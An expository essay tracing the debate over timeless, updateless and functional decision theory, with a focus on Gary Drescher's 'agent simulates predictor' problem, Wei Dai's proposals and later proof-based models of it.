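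The rule gives the right answer about pi, but Drescher asked how the agent was supposed to apply it. To know which observations to treat specially, the agent has to know which ones depend on its decision, and the rule was meant to define that dependence. Yudkowsky ended up with a rule about any mathematical knowledge gained by observing something descended from the agent's decision, and could only hope it was a special case of something more elegant. Drescher suggested writing out both versions of TDT in full and defining every sense of "depends".

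A simpler ban on inferring one mathematical fact from another by way of a physical observation doesn't work either. A commenter described a game in which you choose a number C from 0 to 2, a hidden computation produces another number E from 0 to 2, and you win 10^((E + C) mod 3). A perfect predictor forecasts your choice as D, and a screen shows F = (E − D) mod 3. If you always choose (F + 1) mod 3, you win 100 whatever E is. If the ban stops you from using the screen to learn about E, you can only guess, and you win 1, 10 or 100 with equal probability.

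### Two programs for the same boxes

Dai answered the problem about pi with a short program, P, that represents the whole situation. P computes E and then runs the agent's code, S, on the input "box contains $1M" to get D. To get the real choice, P runs S on that input again if exactly one of E and D is true, and on "box is empty" otherwise. To represent how much the agent cares about the digit, P adds a billion to the payout whenever E is true.

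The bonus is worth $100 million on average whatever S returns, so it cancels out, and one-boxing after seeing the million is better by $799,100. UDT gets this right because it ignores the sight of the money when working out what depends on what.

Drescher called the solution very elegant but thought that it relied on how Dai had written the program. P calls S in two places, once for the prediction and once for the choice, so both change together. Drescher wrote a rival program, P1, in which the predictor runs a fixed piece of code called S1. In fact S1 gives the same answers as S. But if S had returned something else, S1 would not have changed, which is just what a two-boxer believes. Without the bonus, the average payoffs are:

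| Program | S takes the large box only | S takes both |
|---|---|---|
| P | $900,100 | $101,000 |
| P1, if S1 takes the large box only | $900,100 | $901,000 |
| P1, if S1 takes both | $100,900 | $101,000 |

Two-boxing is better on either line for P1. Yet the two programs always have the same actual outcome. Both pay $900,100 if S and S1 both one-box, and $101,000 if S and S1 both two-box. The programs differ only in what would happen if S did something it does not do.

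One commenter said that if two translations of a problem give different results for some input, the problem is underspecified. On this view, P1 describes a different game, in which the predictor simulates somebody else. Drescher answered that the physical description was complete and the solution was underspecified. A decision theory should determine from the physical facts what would follow from each choice. If the programmer has to supply those answers by choosing P over P1, the theory leaves out the main thing that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

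Dai replied that a real AI would start with all possible world programs and find out which of them call it with the inputs it has received, including Omega's explanation of the game. This explains how an agent could learn the physical facts, but not how it would choose between P and P1, since they agree on those facts.

The best defence of UDT is that S is also a fixed piece of code. If S1 is an exact copy of S, then P and P1 are the same program with different labels, and supposing that S returns something else should change what S1 returns too. A two-boxer who rejects this has to imagine either one function returning two outputs for the same input or a fault in one of the machines. This defence is strong when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's code. But Drescher had already pointed out that two computations can run on different hardware, use different algorithms and agree only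 on some inputs. The agent then has to decide which of these facts would still hold if it chose differently, so Drescher's demand still applies to any predictor that does not run the agent's own code.

### Functional decision theory and its critics

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky presented TDT as an extension of causal networks that represents uncertainty about correlated computations. An agent can use such a network to represent a dependence between two computations, but it still has to discover that dependence.

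*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) calls the relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two calculators that work out the same sum, and between a prediction and an act insofar as the predictor makes no errors. Causal dependence is a special case of it, but statistical correlation alone is not enough. On a natural reading, this handles the problem about pi, because the module that computes the digit is not running the agent's decision function. But we already know the answer in that case, and Drescher had asked for a rule that would produce such answers.

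*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the lack of any method for detecting these dependencies from raw data as the biggest open problem in FDT.

Drescher's case is also awkward for Schwarz's alternative to FDT's impossible suppositions, because you still have to decide which fact to hold fixed. If you see the million and suppose that you are a two-boxer, you can hold fixed that you see the money and infer that the digit is zero, or hold fixed the odds on the digit and infer that the box would probably have been empty.

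Defenders of CDT have a similar problem when the laws of physics are deterministic. If you had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have had to be different, as Drescher's example about raising his hand shows. Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga argue that deterministic laws pose a dilemma for CDT, and Fusco (2023) defends CDT against it, partly by treating the laws as a kind of predictor.

More recent work on causal models leaves Drescher's question about the two programs open. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) computes a counterfactual from a set of equations by replacing the equation for the variable being changed with a constant, then recomputing the rest. One requirement, called consistency, is that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. P and P1 both meet this requirement because they pay the same for whatever S really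 returns, so whoever writes the equations has to choose between them.

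## The agent that simulates its predictor, and what else followed

When a predictor runs the agent's own code, it is fairly clear that a different choice would have meant a different prediction. In April 2010 Drescher proposed a problem in which the predictor has too little computing power to run that code, so it reasons about the agent in general terms, much as people predict each other.

Agent simulates predictor (ASP) uses the boxes and payoffs of the original Newcomb's problem. The predictor knows that the agent runs UDT and how much computing power the agent has, which is enough to simulate the predictor in full. The agent runs the simulation, learns whether the large box is full or empty, and assigns that outcome a probability of 1. Drescher pointed out that a probability of 1 stays the same whatever else the agent supposes, including a different choice. The agent therefore calculates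 that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

The predictor can follow this argument without running the agent. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes whatever the simulation shows, so it leaves the large box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent with a different decision theory would get $1,000,000 if the predictor could tell that it would one-box.

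UDT's main attraction was that the agent still followed the best policy after seeing that a box was full or empty. But Dai's theory lets an agent rely on its calculations, as he had argued about the digit of pi, and a simulation is a calculation. The agent gets the same information by computing the contents of an opaque box as by looking into a transparent one, yet UDT works only in the second case. This supports Drescher's earlier doubt that learning a fact by reasoning differs in any important way from learning it by observation.

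### Dai's earlier cases

When Slepnev published the problem in 2011, Drescher commented that Dai and others had already discussed Prisoner's Dilemma cases with a similar difficulty, which he had "distilled" into ASP.

Dai described one of these in a message to the workshop's mailing list, which he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. Two UDT agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Agent A must decide within 10^100 steps of computation, while B has vastly more. While working out the consequences of each choice, B is likely to prove by accident what A does, simply by simulating A. B then treats A's move as settled and defects. Dai had first raised this in the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and he later named it the "unintentional simulation" problem. Drescher replaced A with a predictor that has no stake in the game, which shows that the problem doesn't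 come from a conflict of interest.

On 12 April 2010, after the workshop, Dai told the list that he had used "Gary's trick of converting multi-agent problems into Newcomb variants" to produce two more. In the first, Omega runs an exact simulation of you for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation one-boxes within that time. You get 10^200 steps for the real decision, so if you use them all, Omega will not predict one-boxing. In the second, Omega puts $1 million in each of a million boxes except the one it predicts you will choose, so you want to be hard to predict. Dai concluded that the world can respond to many features of a computation besides its final output.

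### Is the predictor a rock?

In November 2010 Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, listed ASP among five open problems in a comment on his post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010). Nesov replied that the predictor was in effect "a rock" that did not depend on the agent's decision, and that the problem stipulated a two-boxing rock rather than a one-boxing one.

Drescher agreed that the prediction did not depend on the decision in UDT's sense of "depend". But he asked whether that was the right sense to use when choosing, and said that "the fact that UDT itself says so is insufficient reason to agree". He had made much the same complaint about TDT.

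Nesov answered that the arguments for UDT's sense of dependence might be strong enough to settle this case too. He also thought it was a mistake to compare the agent with a luckier one-boxer, because the two face different problems, one with an empty box and one with a full one, and an agent has to work out what to do in the problem it is in. Slepnev sided with Drescher because a human like himself could win in this situation where UDT could not.

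Nesov's argument is hard to reconcile with one-boxing in the original problem, because two-boxers also say that one-boxers face a different, more favorable problem and that an agent should do its best with the boxes in front of it. Nesov could answer that Newcomb's predictor depends on the decision and this predictor doesn't, but he would then face Drescher's question again about what "depends" should mean.

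Thirteen years later, Dai replied in the same thread, denying that the predictor was a rock because it reaches its prediction by reasoning from facts about how the agent thinks. He said the underlying fault was UDT's failure to be updateless about logical facts. Nesov responded that he now preferred a version in which the agent may simulate the predictor but does not have to.

### Is the problem fair?

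ASP is consistent, though one reader of Slepnev's 2011 post thought it contradicted itself, because the predictor seems to respond to the agent while the agent treats the prediction as fixed. The predictor expects two-boxing, and the agent two-boxes. The agent believes the box would still have been empty if it had one-boxed, and Drescher asks whether it should believe that.

Others objected that the prediction depends on how an agent decides as well as on what it decides. The predictor can easily predict an agent that reaches one-boxing by a short argument, but not one that gets there by a long simulation. One commenter concluded that ASP was no longer in the same class as Newcomb's problem, though not quite in that of a game that rewards people for choosing options alphabetically. Another thought that a predictor should have access only to the agent's strategy, meaning what the agent would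 do on each observation, and called the problem ill-posed.

An important difference between ASP and the alphabetical game is that Drescher's predictor only has to predict which boxes the agent will take. It examines the agent's reasoning because it has no other way to predict the choice. Any predictor weaker than the agent is in that position, so a theory that excludes such cases excludes many of the situations it might have to handle.

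One example is a bargaining game on Slepnev's 2010 list. Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total $10 or less, both get what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human playing against a superintelligence can demand $9. The superintelligence foresees this by simulating the human, and its best response is to ask for $1. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from 2015, quotes Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's description of a very similar game, in which the stronger player follows UDT. Dai explained the human's advantage in the same way as the predictor's. The human knows the opponent will work out the demand and adapt to it.

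### A model with proofs

Slepnev made ASP precise by having both the agent and the predictor search for proofs. The agent examines every proof up to some length M and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor can search only up to a much smaller length N, but it has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent, meaning that the system never proves a contradiction.

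The predictor reasons as follows:

1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that the large box contains some amount X.
2. It will therefore prove that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + $1,000.
3. It would one-box only if it also found a proof that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000.
4. If it did one-box, the two proofs would give different payoffs for the action it really took, so its proof system would be inconsistent. The extra axiom rules this out.

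The predictor concludes that the agent will two-box, without having to know X, and leaves the box empty. One commenter considered the extra axiom an unfair advantage, but giving the agent a matching axiom about the predictor would make both systems inconsistent.

In a later model, much depends on which side has the stronger axioms. The model uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. If the predictor has ZFC but can only use proofs up to a certain length, and the agent has Peano arithmetic with no limit on proof length, the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000, as in Slepnev's model.

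Swapping the two systems and their limits lets the agent prove in ZFC that it will one-box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it will. From this it can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and it can't prove that any action leads to more. It one-boxes, and the box is full. The agent with less computing power wins because it can trust the predictor's proofs.

In the losing case, the agent doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and a commenter thought this might justify two-boxing. The commenter was still worried because the agent proves one-boxing would pay nothing and never proves it would pay $1,000,000.

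### Choosing a policy before thinking further

In 2010 a reader suggested that the agent could avoid the problem by not running the simulation. Slepnev replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that gave this answer automatically, and that existing versions of UDT had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". Nesov later suggested that the agent might decide quickly, using a small part of its resources, so that the predictor could follow its reasoning.

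Dai had sent the list a more detailed proposal, UDT2, in January 2011. A UDT2 agent regularly interrupts its reasoning to check what would happen if it turned itself into each of the programs it could become. One of these programs continues the reasoning and checks again later. In the prisoner's dilemma with unequal computing power, A could become a program, K, that cooperates only if both agents become K within a time limit. B's extra power then doesn't hurt B, because B can prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K, and so B becomes K.

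Dai told the list that UDT2 also solved ASP, but he left out the details. Presumably the agent would turn itself into a one-boxer while its reasoning was still simple enough for the predictor to follow. UDT2 is probably the "tentative new decision theory" that Slepnev mentioned when he published ASP. When Dai reposted the message, he said he was no longer very happy with UDT2.

One difficulty is that the agent has to choose its policy while it still knows very little. In a 2019 critique of UDT, a researcher noted that logical induction, the best available method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, comes with almost no guarantees about its early estimates. Two such agents might also race to commit first, each trying to decide before it understands the other.

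Another approach is to let the agent learn from experience. If it meets many predictors, it may notice that the large box is full whenever it one-boxes without running computation-heavy simulations. This could plausibly produce good behaviour over a long series of games. It helps less if the agent expects to play only one game, and Drescher's agent plays only one.

In 2016 Drescher proposed two amendments that make it harder to win by stopping early. Under the first, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a full simulation of the predictor before naming its boxes. It can then no longer win by declining to simulate, which also removes the option in Nesov's preferred version. A UDT2 agent might still win if it realised early enough that it should become a program that prints the simulation and then one-boxes regardless.

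The second amendment encrypts the rules of the game with the simulation as the key, so by the time the agent learns what it is playing, it already knows what the predictor did. To one-box, it would need to have adopted some very general policy beforehand, such as acting as it would have wanted to act before doing the calculation. It would then have to follow that policy even though it knows the result.

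This is close to the position of the loser in counterfactual mugging, who hears about the game only after the toss. The loser can imagine the coin landing the other way, but an agent in the amended ASP has to reason about a computation giving a different result from the one it has just seen. That makes the second amendment the more serious threat to UDT2 and to any other theory that relies on choosing a policy early.

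### What else came from the list

Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, from August 2010, did begin on the list. He introduced it as an expanded version of a comment that was a copy of an email to "decision-theory-workshop". It deals with how an agent can, without contradiction, consider an action it will not take, a question like the one Drescher had raised with his actions worth 6 and 7. Slepnev credited Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky with the ideas he built on. He did not mention Drescher, so there is no documented link between Drescher's question and the post.

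In Slepnev's set-up, one program represents the world and calls another, the agent, which can read the source code of both. The agent searches for proofs that an action implies a particular payoff, then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. Since it will take only one action, every proof about another action has a false premise, from which anything follows. Slepnev explained that this does not mislead the agent, because if it proved that some action led to a fantastic payoff, it would take that action. The premise would then be true, and the payoff would have to be real unless arithmetic was inconsistent.

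That argument rules out overestimating the payoff of the action the agent takes, but not underestimating the payoffs of the actions it avoids. A commenter illustrated the danger with an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. Action 1 would pay 1,000 and action 2 would pay 5. The agent is 99% sure that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5, so it takes action 2. Both implications are then true in formal logic, but the first is true only because the agent did not take action 1.

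Drescher found a similar problem in 2013. MIRI had published work on a theory of probability that lets an agent assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. He called it "great work", but doubted that coherence would be enough to prevent such problems for a UDT agent. His example was a statement G that is true if and only if the agent gives it a probability below 0.1. The theory avoids a contradiction by setting the probability at 0.1 and leaving the agent very slightly unsure of its own exact probabilities.

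The agent can choose option A, which pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or option B, which always pays $5. If G has probability 0.1, A should be worth 0.9 × $10 = $9. But suppose the agent is sure that it will choose B. The probability of G given that it chooses A is then a ratio of two numbers that are both practically zero, and coherence does not fix its value. The agent can set it to 0.6, for example, which makes A worth $4. It therefore chooses B, as it was sure it would, and never finds out that it was wrong about A.

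In Drescher's 2009 example, the faulty reasoning made a worse action look better. Here it leads the agent to reject a better action, and that choice keeps the mistake from being corrected. Drescher concluded that a UDT agent needs some further rule for picking its probabilities.

### ASP since then

In a 2014 comment on *Explanations for Less Wrong articles that you didn't understand*, someone who was apparently Slepnev called ASP the "earliest known example" of problems where it matters that a predictor reasons about you instead of simulating you. The other examples were Dai's problem about bargaining and the commenter's own about logical priors, the probabilities an agent should assign to mathematical facts before working them out. The commenter said this was now the branch of decision theory that interested them most.

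Dai returned to the 2010 thread in 2023 and described ASP as "definitely" still open, along with three of the other four problems on Slepnev's list. In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalled that UDT had looked like a clearer advance in the early days, before anyone knew how long its problems would stay open.

Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (November 2025) lists decision theory and the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty among the problems that may need explaining to a wider audience. Work on UDT also continues. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results, for several versions of UDT, about when agents keep their properties over time. As of November 2026, however, LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* topic page was still a stub, and the newest post listed there was about eight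 years old.
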